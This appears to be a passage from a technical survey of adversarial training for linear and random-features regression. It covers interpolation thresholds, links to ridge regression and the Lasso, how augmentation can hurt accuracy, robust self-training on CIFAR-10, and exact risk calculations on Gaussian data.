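Missing targets therefore pays off only if εt exceeds the mean absolute residual. Let aᵢ be the rate at which N changes as the target yᵢ changes. Missing target i by a small amount s lowers the norm by at most |aᵢ|s and raises the mean absolute residual by s/n. The most profitable target to miss is the one with the largest |aᵢ|, and even there interpolation remains optimal as long as

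ε ≤ 1 / (n × largest |aᵢ|)

Ribeiro and colleagues obtain these rates by solving a second optimisation problem, so anyone with the training data can compute the threshold. Ridge regression has no threshold because it squares the residual. When a model misses a target by a very small s, the loss grows by s², which is much less than the reduction in the penalty from smaller weights, so some shrinkage always lowers the total.

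The next example has two training points, one with input (1, 0) and target 1, and the other with input (0, 1) and target 0. The minimum-norm interpolator is w = (1, 0), and its norm changes at rate 1 with the first target and rate 0 with the second. The threshold for an ℓ2 attack is therefore 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. The table gives the first weight under adversarial training and under ridge regression with λ = ε². The second weight is zero throughout.

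| Radius ε | First weight, adversarial training | First weight, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

At ε = 1, adversarial training sets all weights to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ |yᵢ|, with the numerator measured in the norm of the attack. In this example, adversarial training shrinks the weights gradually as ε increases between the two thresholds. With a single data point, the thresholds coincide and the solution jumps.

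To test the theorem, Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 training points with 200 independent Gaussian features and noisy targets, and fitted them at many radii. As they weakened the penalty in ridge regression or the Lasso (least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖₁), the training error declined steadily. When they shrank the radius in adversarial training, the error fell abruptly to zero at the computed threshold. They saw the same drop when they predicted a trait of wheat plants from genetic markers.

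In their simulations with 60 points, the threshold rose with the number of features. A simple case shows why. If the inputs are orthogonal with length √d and each target is 1 or −1, the threshold for an ℓ2 attack is √(d/n) = √γ. With 60 points and 6,000 features, it is 10, about 13% of the length of each input. In very high dimensions, a perturbation can therefore be quite large without affecting the fitted weights.

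### When the solution matches ridge regression or the Lasso

Above the interpolation threshold, adversarial training can behave like an ordinary penalty. The Lasso penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm used to bound the attack. This suggests that ℓ∞ training should resemble the Lasso and ℓ2 training should resemble ridge regression. Unlike ridge regression, the Lasso sets many weights exactly to zero.

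Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the match is exact. Suppose all targets are positive, each feature has mean zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that every prediction is below its target. Then every residual is positive, so the mean absolute residual is the mean of yᵢ − w·xᵢ. The predictions average to zero because the features do, so this mean equals the average target ȳ for all such weights. The cross term becomes 2εȳ‖w‖*, an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient.

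With an ℓ∞ attack, the solution is then also a Lasso solution for some λ, and with an ℓ2 attack it is a ridge solution for some λ. The conversion from the radius to λ depends on the size of the fitted weights. For the Lasso, λ = 2ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖₁), so the two methods give the same solutions but at different settings.

The match can also hold when some residuals are negative. The general condition is that the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its residual, sum to zero. The two-point example meets this condition because its inputs are both 1 and its residuals have opposite signs, so its mean absolute residual stayed at 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the condition holds approximately in large samples when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. They state the equivalence for models with more training points than weights, so it does not apply to models that can interpolate.

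The comparison used records of 442 diabetes patients, with 10 measurements to predict the progress of the disease. Across regularisation strengths, the weights from ℓ∞ training and the Lasso were almost indistinguishable, even outside the range where the exact conditions held. Training with ℓ2 attacks resembled ridge regression up to an attack radius of about 0.3, where all its weights dropped to zero, whereas the ridge weights only shrank towards zero.

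### Choosing a radius without knowing the noise

The best Lasso penalty depends on how noisy the targets are. In the standard guarantee, λ must exceed 3‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖∞ / n, where ξᵢ is the noise in target i. If the noise becomes ten times larger, this lower bound does too, but in practice nobody observes the noise.

For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee when the radius exceeds

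3‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖∞ / Σᵢ |ξᵢ|

Multiplying the noise by ten now multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the required radius stays the same. The penalty adjusts to the noise even at a fixed radius because the cross term's coefficient contains the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise. With Gaussian noise, a radius proportional to √(log d / n) is enough.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use this to set a default radius. They draw random Gaussian vectors in place of the unknown noise, compute the ratio above without the factor 3, and take its 95th percentile. That ratio is also the radius at which adversarial training sets every weight to zero when the targets are ξ. On purely random targets, the default radius therefore sets every weight to zero about 95% of the time.

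The same work makes adversarial training practical for large linear problems by solving a series of ridge regressions. After each one, the algorithm recomputes the penalty and gives more weight to points with small residuals. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the algorithm took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. With the default radius, the model explained 35% of the variance in the trait on test data. The Lasso explained 38%, with its penalty tuned by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data), but the ranges for the two methods overlapped widely.

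Adversarial training did better than the tuned Lasso on all seven regression datasets when the test inputs were attacked with radius 0.2, but the margin varied widely. Its R² (the share of variance explained, which is negative for a model worse than predicting the mean) was 0.18 against the Lasso's −0.37 on the abalone dataset, and 0.64 against 0.61 on diamonds.

Xie and Huo prove a stronger guarantee for sparse problems, in which only s of the d true weights are nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas Xie and Huo obtain an error of order s log d / n, which no method can improve on by more than a logarithmic factor. The inputs must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out features so strongly correlated that different, nearly sparse weights make almost the same predictions. Xie and Huo set the radius to about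 5.5 × √(log d / n). For 1,000 points and 10,000 features this is about 0.52, in units where a feature's root mean square is at most 1.

The bound has large constants, including a factor of 192, so it describes how the error scales but doesn't predict its size. Both guarantees also concern prediction error on the unperturbed training inputs, measured against the noiseless values. They allow the radius to shrink as the amount of data grows, whereas a defence against a real attack has to keep it fixed.

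*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends two results to models that are linear in nonlinear features: the closed form and the choice of radius that doesn't require knowing the noise level. Both carry over as long as the attacker perturbs the features instead of the inputs.

### Robust regression and the square-root Lasso

Statisticians had linked worst-case perturbations to the Lasso before adversarial training became popular. Robust regression finds the weights w that minimise the largest value of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ over a set of allowed disturbances Δ, where X is the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature. If each row of Δ has size at most ε, so that the limit applies to each example separately, the solution is the same as that of adversarial training.

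In 2008 Xu, Caramanis and Mannor instead limited each column of Δ to Euclidean length ε, which gives every feature a budget to spend across all the examples. The worst disturbance then lines up every column with the vector of residuals, and robust regression minimises

‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁

This is the square-root Lasso, which has the same penalty as the Lasso but takes the square root of the squared loss. Like those for ℓ∞ adversarial training, its guarantees do not require knowing the noise level.

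It also has an interpolation threshold. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) shows that its estimators with a square-root loss coincide with the minimum-norm interpolator whenever the penalty is below a critical value. The exact threshold is therefore not unique to adversarial training. It arises because near zero these losses grow in proportion to the size of the residuals, as in the proof above, rather than its square.

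*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) places adversarial training and the square-root Lasso in one family. Adversarial training limits how far each training point may move. The square-root Lasso corresponds to a limit on the root mean square distance over all points, so the attacker can move some points further than others. The threshold is higher for the square-root Lasso. For the two points with orthogonal inputs and an ℓ2 attack, a root mean square limit raises it from 0.5 to about 0.71.

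### Consequences for robust overfitting

Adversarial training reaches the same interpolator at every radius up to the threshold. For ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent on ordinary least squares, started from zero, also reaches this interpolator without any attack. If the targets contain noise, the model fits all of it, so adversarial training at a small radius gives no protection. The robust training error is then ε²‖w‖₂², which can be very small even if the model predicts badly on new data.

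Interpolation can increase standard test error, as the wheat data show. With 252 training plants and 1,000 genetic markers, ℓ∞ training at the best radius had a clearly lower test error than the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, which any radius below the threshold would have produced. With up to 16,000 markers, the difference largely disappeared. Too small a radius can therefore cause overfitting in the same way as too small a ridge penalty, but the harm depends on the number of features. For robust error, the corresponding results are in the work of Donhauser and colleagues and the exact risk curves for Gaussian data.

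The closed form also shows that standard and robust test error can move in opposite directions, as they did on CIFAR-10. Suppose that between two stages of training, the standard test error of a linear model falls from 1.00 to 0.96 while the length of its weight vector grows from 1 to 1.5. For Gaussian residuals and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, the robust test error rises from 1.17 to 1.22, because a longer weight vector makes each attack more effective. Weights grow as gradient descent moves from zero towards an interpolator, so linear regression offers a possible mechanism for this divergence between the two errors.

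The linear model explains less well why ordinary training of similar networks showed no comparable rise in test error. In linear regression with a small ℓ2 radius, both kinds of training end at the same weights, so they memorise the same noise. At larger radii the model stops interpolating, and adversarial training then acts as a stronger penalty that limits overfitting. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 weakens at radii above 8/255, but it does not explain why the overfitting grows between 2/255 and 8/255.

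## Adding correctly labelled perturbed points to a noise-free regression

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with noise-free targets, where perturbed points are added to the training set once, with correct targets. In ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, the perturbed points change with the model, and some cross the true boundary and so have wrong labels. The paper compares two minimum-norm interpolators, one fitted to the original points and one to the enlarged set.

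Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correctly labelled perturbed points to a noise-free regression can make its predictions worse, even on unperturbed inputs, although each added point rules out some wrong weights and never the true ones.

### An example in three dimensions

Let the true weights be w* = (1, 0, 0), so the target is the first coordinate. The only training point is (1, 1, 0), with target 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which splits the weight equally between the first two coordinates because the data do not show which of them matters.

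The perturbation (0, 1, 1) is orthogonal to w*, so it leaves the target unchanged. Adding it to the training point gives a second point, (1, 2, 1), also with target 1. A model that fits both points must have w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 0, so its weights have the form (1 − t, t, −t). The true weights have t = 0, but the shortest vector of this form has t = 1/3, which gives (2/3, 1/3, −1/3).

The first two weights are now closer to the truth, but the third has moved from its correct value of 0 to −1/3. Fitting the new point only requires the second and third weights to cancel. Reducing the second weight to 0 would achieve this, but reducing it part of the way and making the third weight negative gives a shorter weight vector.

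Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much each coordinate varies in new data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, the standard risk is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the variance of its coordinate.

| Variances of the coordinates | Risk of the original fit | Risk of the augmented fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

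With variances (1, 1, 10), the error of 1/3 in the third weight alone contributes 10/9 to the risk. The augmented fit has the higher risk whenever the third variance exceeds 2.5. Each fit depends only on the training points, so it is the same in both rows.

### When the standard risk rises

In general, the standard risk of weights w is (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*), where Σ is the population covariance, the matrix that records how strongly new inputs vary in each direction. Let c be the change that augmentation makes to the weights, and let e be the error that remains, the true weights minus the augmented ones. The theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues is then

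risk of original fit − risk of augmented fit = cᵀΣc + 2cᵀΣe

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of correcting the weights along c. The second can be negative, and the standard risk rises when the sum of the two is negative. In the example, c = (1/6, −1/6, −1/3) and e = (1/3, −1/3, 1/3). With variances (1, 1, 10), the two terms are 1.17 and −2.00. Their sum is −0.83, which corresponds to the 0.83 increase in risk in the table.

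With equal variances, the second term vanishes because c and e are orthogonal. The change c is a combination of the training inputs, and e is orthogonal to all of them because the augmented fit and the true weights agree on every training point. Augmentation therefore cannot raise the risk. Unequal variances stretch some directions more than others, so c and e may no longer be orthogonal after the stretching.

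Augmentation is also safe when the enlarged set spans the whole space, since e is then zero. For a single extra point, only the part outside the span of the original inputs matters. If this part is an eigenvector of Σ, the point is safe for every w*. If it mixes eigenvectors with different variances, the augmented fit is worse for some w*. In the example, this part is (−1/2, 1/2, 1), which mixes eigenvectors with variances 1 and 10.

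The formula covers any correctly labelled extra points, perturbed or not. In an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, the training point is (0, 0, 1) and the extra point is (1, 1, 0). If the first two true weights are 1 and 0, adding the extra point moves the fitted values of those weights from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). The risk rises if the second coordinate's variance is more than three times the first's. The harm therefore comes from a mismatch between the norm the fit minimises and the covariance that determines the risk.

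They also prove that the risk can increase by a large amount only if the true weight vector is much longer than that of the original fit, which means that the true function must be more complex than the one fitted to a few samples.

### A staircase fitted with splines

A curve-fitting example shows the same effect on a larger scale. The true function is a staircase that rounds its input down to a whole number, so inputs of 3 and 3.2 both have target 3. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance ε above a whole number. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Training picks the curve that passes through the data with roughly the least bending, measured by the total squared second derivative. This is a minimum-norm linear regression on transformed inputs, so the theorem applies.

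Suppose the staircase has ten steps and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A straight line fits these points exactly. It predicts the correct value at every whole number up to 9 and errs only on the rare inputs between whole numbers.

Now suppose the training set also contains the flat part of each step, from t to t + ε, with the correct target t. The curve has to flatten at every step, so it leaves the last one with slope zero. Continuing straight requires no bending, so the curve predicts 4 for all larger inputs. At 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives a mean squared error of 11 on inputs that the straight line predicted perfectly.

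Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this harm has no upper limit. They let the number of steps s grow in proportion to the number of samples, and make both the upper half of the staircase and the inputs between whole numbers increasingly rare. The straight-line fit's risk then tends to zero, while the ratio of the augmented fit's risk to the straight-line fit's risk grows at least as fast as s².

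In this problem, the inputs vary most along directions that correspond to long waves across the whole range, and least along directions that correspond to short, local waves. Matching a flat step mostly requires short waves, but the perturbed points also have a component along the long ones. Fitting these points therefore changes the overall shape of the curve, where errors add the most to prediction error.

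### Why more data reduces the harm

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) had earlier fitted the staircase to noisy targets by actual adversarial training, with a penalty on bending. They chose the penalty for each method and sample size to minimise test error. With few samples, adversarial training had a higher standard test error than ordinary training. The difference shrank as the sample grew, and eventually adversarial training did better. Once the training set covered all the steps, the staircase shape it had learned was correct everywhere.

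The loss in this experiment is convex, so the harm cannot come from an optimiser getting stuck in a poor solution. Randomly chosen perturbations did similar harm on small samples, so the harm does not depend on using worst-case perturbations. In this problem, plain data augmentation and adversarial training fail for the same reason.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs. When the true function was a flat line, adversarial training gave a lower test error than ordinary training, because fitting one target across several nearby inputs reduces the influence of noise. The adversarially trained network also had a lower error on unperturbed MNIST images, especially when there were few training images.

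Other explanations of the loss in standard accuracy do not depend on sample size. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that standard accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple classification problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into standard error and boundary error, and bases TRADES on this split. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that no classifier in these papers' examples can be both accurate and robust, so even infinite data would not remove the conflict. They argue that image recognition is different, since people correctly classify both original and imperceptibly altered images.

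To test this, they trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with attack radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, as their account predicts. It had not closed at 50,000 images, so the claim that it disappears with enough data is an extrapolation. With only about 100 images, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate, which their account does not predict.

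### Robust self-training

Since the harm comes from ignoring the covariance, and inputs without labels are enough to estimate it, unlabelled data can help. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a procedure called robust self-training, originally to lower robust error. (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently tested unlabelled images for the same purpose.) It has three steps:

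1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a second model adversarially on the labelled and pseudo-labelled data together.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse an idealised version. It considers only weights that fit every labelled point and whose predictions no consistent perturbation can change. Among these, it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model. With w₀ for the ordinary model's weights, it minimises

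(w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀)

In the three-dimensional example, the candidates are again the weights (1 − t, t, −t), and w₀ = (1/2, 1/2, 0). With variances (1, 1, 10), the quantity to minimise is 2(t − 1/2)² + 10t², which is smallest at t = 1/12. This gives weights of about (0.92, 0.08, −0.08) and a standard risk of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the original fit and 1.33 for the augmented one.

The resulting model's standard risk never exceeds the ordinary model's. If we measure squared distance with Σ, the standard risk is the squared distance from the true weights. The candidate weights form a flat set, such as a line or plane, that contains the true weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from w₀ to the nearest point in this set cannot increase the distance to the true weights. In the example, the original risk of 0.50 is the sum of the squared distance moved, 0.42, and the remaining risk, 0.08.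 The model's robust risk equals its standard risk because no allowed perturbation changes its prediction.

In the example, plain augmentation also moves w₀ to the nearest candidate, but under a distance that weights every direction equally. This always brings the weights closer to the true ones in Euclidean distance, though it does not guarantee a lower risk when the variances differ.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data, a known set of consistent perturbations, and noise-free targets. With noisy targets, the true weights would not fit the labelled points exactly, so they would not be among the candidates and the argument would fail.

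### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training with the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 unlabelled ones that Carmon and colleagues had collected. They used an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255. The table shows their accuracies converted to error percentages.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Robust error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 99.2 | 4.8 |
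| Adversarial training | none | 54.2 | 12.7 |
| TRADES | none | 44.6 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 99.7 | 3.6 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial training | 500,000 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Robust self-training lowered standard and robust error for both methods, but some loss of standard accuracy remained. Under the linear guarantee, its standard error would be no higher than the 4.8% of ordinary training, whereas the lowest it reached in the table is 8.2%. Ordinary self-training on the same unlabelled images reached 3.6%, which is 4.6 points lower. Without those images, the gap between robust and ordinary training was 7.9 points.

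At smaller radii, the networks behaved as the theorem predicts. With a smaller network and a radius of 2/255, standard error was 5.4% for ordinary training, 7.3% for adversarial training and 4.9% for robust self-training. Robust error fell from 22.1% with adversarial training to 16.5% with robust self-training.

Early stopping alone can produce much of the improvement in robust error at 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2019 that the adversarially trained model with 54.2% robust error had fitted its attacked training images perfectly. Rice and colleagues later stopped the same kind of training early and reached about 43%, close to the 41.5% here, although the attacks differed slightly. But their early-stopped network had a standard error of 13.9%, so early stopping does not explain the improvement in standard accuracy.

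That improvement depends on the pseudo-labels. A variant without them, which only required stable predictions on the unlabelled images, had a robust error of 43.5% and a standard error of 16.8%. This agrees with the linear analysis, in which staying close to the ordinary model's predictions protects standard accuracy.

Robust self-training also helped where adversarial training did not raise standard error. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random alterations gave a standard error of 5.0%, compared with 5.4% for ordinary training. Robust self-training lowered standard error to 4.2% and robust error from 26.1% to 24.9%.

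Accurate labels for the extra data matter little. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 additional images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy by training on them. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

The relevance of the images matters more. Carmon and colleagues used a trained classifier to pick their 500,000 images from a collection of 80 million, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 such images raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but warned that larger selections contain more images that belong to none of the ten classes. The linear theorem assumes that unlabelled inputs follow the test distribution, but images selected this way can only approximate it.

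### Robust error during training

The theorem compares the standard risk of two fully fitted models, so it explains a loss of standard accuracy that shrinks with more data. It does not directly explain why robust test error rises as training continues.

To follow training in the three-dimensional example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variances (1, 1, 10) and an attacker may shift any input by ±(0, 1, 1). Gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimizes half the summed squared error on the two points (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), with step size 0.1. The robust training error in the table is the largest squared error this attack can cause on the original training point.

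| Steps | Robust training error | Robust risk | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Robust risk is lowest after 21 steps and then rises by half, while robust training error keeps falling. This is robust overfitting without any noise or wrong labels. Gradient descent on the original point alone steadily lowers the standard risk from 1 to 0.50, so ordinary training does not overfit here. If all three variances are 1, the late rise in robust risk disappears.

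By the end, the augmented fit's robust risk is no lower than the original fit's 1.31. The attack no longer changes the model's predictions, but the model's error on unperturbed inputs has grown enough to cancel that benefit.

In the example, both risks rise and the gap between them closes, whereas on CIFAR-10 standard error fell slightly while robust error rose. The ImageNet runs of Rice and colleagues are a closer match because both errors rose, although a large gap remained. A mismatch between the norm and the covariance can therefore produce a late rise in robust error, but not alongside the fall in standard error seen on CIFAR-10, at least when the trained model is completely unaffected by the attack.

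## Exact risk of adversarial training on Gaussian data

The examples so far had only a few weights. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the standard and robust risks of adversarial training for large random datasets and shows how both depend on the amount of data.

In their model, each input has d independent standard normal coordinates, and its target is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The attack has ℓ2 radius ε, and training minimises the mean of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₂)², as before. Inputs vary equally in all directions, so the mismatch between norm and covariance that occurred in the noise-free regression cannot arise.

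A Gaussian input has a length of about √d, or about 32 for d = 1,000. An attack of radius 0.5 changes this input by less than 2% of its length but can still move the prediction by 0.5‖w‖₂.

For a model with weights w, the standard risk S and the robust risk R are

S = σ² + ‖w − w*‖₂²

R = S + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖₂√S + ε²‖w‖₂²

The second formula holds because the residual on a new input is Gaussian with variance S, and the attack adds ε‖w‖₂ to its absolute value. Both risks therefore depend on the weights only through their norm, ‖w‖₂, and the norm of their error, ‖w − w*‖₂.

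### The best tradeoff with unlimited data

The true weights w* have the lowest possible standard risk, and unlimited data would determine them exactly. But a different set of weights can have lower robust risk, because an attack has less effect on a model whose weights have a smaller norm.

To find the best possible tradeoffs, Javanmard and colleagues minimise the robust risk plus m times the standard risk, for every m from zero upwards. The solution is always a shrunken copy of the true weights,

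w = w* / (1 + λ), where λ = (ε² + √(2/π) εA) / (1 + m + √(2/π) ε/A)

Here A is the root mean square residual divided by the length of the weight vector, √S/‖w‖₂. It depends on w, so the two equations must hold simultaneously. With these inputs and unlimited data, ridge regression with penalty λ gives the same weights, so every optimal tradeoff is a ridge solution.

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5. Minimising the robust risk alone (m = 0) gives A ≈ 2.15 and λ ≈ 0.93, so the best weights under attack are about 0.52 times the true ones. The table compares several multiples of w*.

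| Multiple of the true weights | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain in robustness comes with only a small increase in standard risk. Shrinking the weights to 0.75 lowers the robust risk by 0.23 and raises the standard risk by 0.06. Shrinking them further to 0.52 lowers the robust risk by only another 0.06 and raises the standard risk by 0.17. Below 0.52, both risks rise. Under this attack, the true weights have a slightly higher robust risk than a model that predicts zero for every input.

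This tradeoff exists because the attack can change an input's true target. More data cannot remove the tradeoff, unlike the loss of accuracy that Raghunathan and colleagues traced to small samples. Against consistent perturbations, which leave the true target unchanged, the true weights would have a robust risk of 1, equal to their standard risk, and there would be no tradeoff.

Moving up the table from 0.52 to 1 lowers the standard risk and raises the robust risk, as late training did on CIFAR-10. But adversarial training on unlimited data would stop at 0.52, so any overfitting has to come from the limited sample.

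### Reducing training to a few numbers

With a limited sample, the fitted weights depend on all n × d random numbers in the training inputs. Javanmard and colleagues calculate the weights' typical length and error using the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which lets them replace the random input matrix with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d.

To put the training problem in the form the theorem needs, they treat the residuals as free variables and add a multiplier for each training point that forces its residual to match the data. The input matrix then appears only in a single product, between the vector of multipliers and the error vector w − w*. The theorem replaces this product with two simpler terms, each of which combines the length of one vector with random noise in the direction of the other. Yehoram Gordon proved an inequality between the two kinds of problem in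 1988. Later work showed that the original and simplified problems have the same solution in the limit if the problem is convex in the weights and concave in the multipliers, as this one is.

Ordinary least squares shows the method at its simplest. Suppose there are 200 training points, 100 dimensions and noise of variance 1, and let α be the length of the error w − w*. If the error pointed in a direction unrelated to the data, each residual would have variance 1 + α², and the vector of 200 residuals would have length √200 × √(1 + α²). But training chooses the direction that best fits the noise, which shortens the vector by up to α√100. The simplified problem is therefore to minimise

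√200 × √(1 + α²) − 10α

The minimum is at α = 1, where the expression equals 20 − 10 = 10. The mean squared training residual is then 10²/200 = 0.5, and the standard risk is 1 + 1² = 2. This risk agrees with Hastie and colleagues' formula, in which noise adds γ/(1 − γ) to the risk, or 1 at γ = 0.5. The term 10α measures how much the model can reduce its training error by fitting noise.

Analyzing adversarial training requires more unknowns, because the loss also contains the absolute residuals and the length of the weights. Javanmard and colleagues reduce the analysis to a problem with five unknown numbers and prove that its solution is unique. From this solution they obtain the length of the weights and the length of the error in the weights, which determine both risks. Their simulations with d = 1,000 lie close to the theoretical curves.

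### Risk with limited data

The next table gives the limiting risks for true weights of length 1, noise of variance 1 and a radius of 0.5 in both training and testing. Above γ = 1, "ordinary" training means the minimum-norm interpolator.

| γ = d/n | Standard risk, ordinary | Standard risk, adversarial | Robust risk, ordinary | Robust risk, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unlimited data) | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
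| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.88 | infinite | 3.32 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 3.11 |

Adversarial training raises the standard risk when data is plentiful but lowers it when data is scarce. With scarce data, shrinking the weights reduces the effect of noise by more than it distorts the true signal. Javanmard and colleagues find that small and moderate radii lower the standard risk whenever d exceeds n. This fits the MNIST experiments, where adversarial training reduced error on unperturbed images most clearly when there were few training images.

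The change from benefit to harm does not happen at d = n. At γ = 0.5, there are twice as many points as dimensions, and adversarial training still lowers the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42. Javanmard and colleagues prove that a small enough radius lowers it at any γ below 1. In the example, the standard risk initially changes with the radius at a rate of

−1.6γ/(1 − γ)²

This rate is −0.2 at γ = 0.1, −3.2 at γ = 0.5 and −144 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.1 there is little noise to remove, and the standard risk already starts to rise at a radius of about 0.15.

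Javanmard and colleagues also vary the training radius while fixing the test radius at 0.5, which gives a curve of standard and robust risks for each sample size. As n/d grows, these curves approach the best possible tradeoff between the two risks. Adversarial training with a well-chosen training radius is therefore optimal in this problem when data are plentiful.

### Double descent and the weakening penalty

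Double descent also occurs under adversarial training, but Javanmard and colleagues find that the peak moves from γ = 1 to larger γ as the radius grows. In the table, the standard risk under adversarial training rises from γ = 1 to γ = 2 and falls by γ = 4.

The peak moves because the penalty delays interpolation. In the example, the adversarially trained model fits 27% of the training points exactly at γ = 1, 87% at γ = 2 and over 99% at γ = 4. By then adversarial training gives almost the same weights as ordinary training, as it does below the interpolation threshold. (The exact threshold itself tends to zero with Gaussian noise, because a larger sample contains more extreme values, but the model still fits nearly all the points.)

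The example also shows why limited data lead to weights that are too large. Adversarial training pulls the weights toward zero with strength ε² + ε × (mean absolute residual)/‖w‖₂, where the residuals are those on the training points. Fitting noise makes these residuals smaller than the residuals on new data, so the pull weakens when the model overfits. At γ = 0.5, the mean absolute residual is 0.64 on the training points and 0.95 on new inputs. At γ = 2, the two values are 0.02 and 1.24.

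| γ = d/n | Pull on the weights | Length of the weights | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unlimited data) | 1.11 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 4.20 |

At γ = 2, the pull is close to its minimum of ε² = 0.25, but a model with such large errors on new data would benefit from a much stronger pull.

In the second and third rows, robust test error is above 2.00, the value for a model with all weights at zero. Going from zero weights to the full adversarial fit therefore lowers robust training error but raises robust test error. A strong enough ridge penalty would keep the weights near zero, so this is robust overfitting in the sense that it occurs as regularisation weakens. Ordinary training has the same problem. At γ = 2, the minimum-norm interpolator has a standard risk of 2.50, also above 2.00, so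 these results do not show that attacks make overfitting worse than usual.

### Random features and the number of parameters

In a linear model, the number of weights equals the input dimension, so changing γ also changes the prediction problem. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the number of weights from the input dimension with a random features model, a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer is trained. Each of its N features is the inner product of the input with a random unit vector, set to zero if negative and then shifted to have mean zero. The targets are still a linear function of the input, with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise.

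The network is nonlinear in its input, so the simple formula for the worst attack is not exact. It holds approximately in high dimensions because an attack of fixed length changes most of the N products very little, so it switches few features on or off. As long as no feature switches, the output is linear in the input, and the attack adds ε times the length of the output's gradient to the absolute residual. Hassani and Javanmard show that the gradient's length is nearly the same for almost all training points.

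They then replace each nonlinear feature with half of the original product plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30. They prove that this replacement, which preserves the feature's variance and its correlation with the input, leaves the limiting robust risk unchanged. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem then reduces the problem to a few numbers, as in linear regression. In simulations with 300 points in 100 dimensions, gradient descent closely matched the predicted curves.

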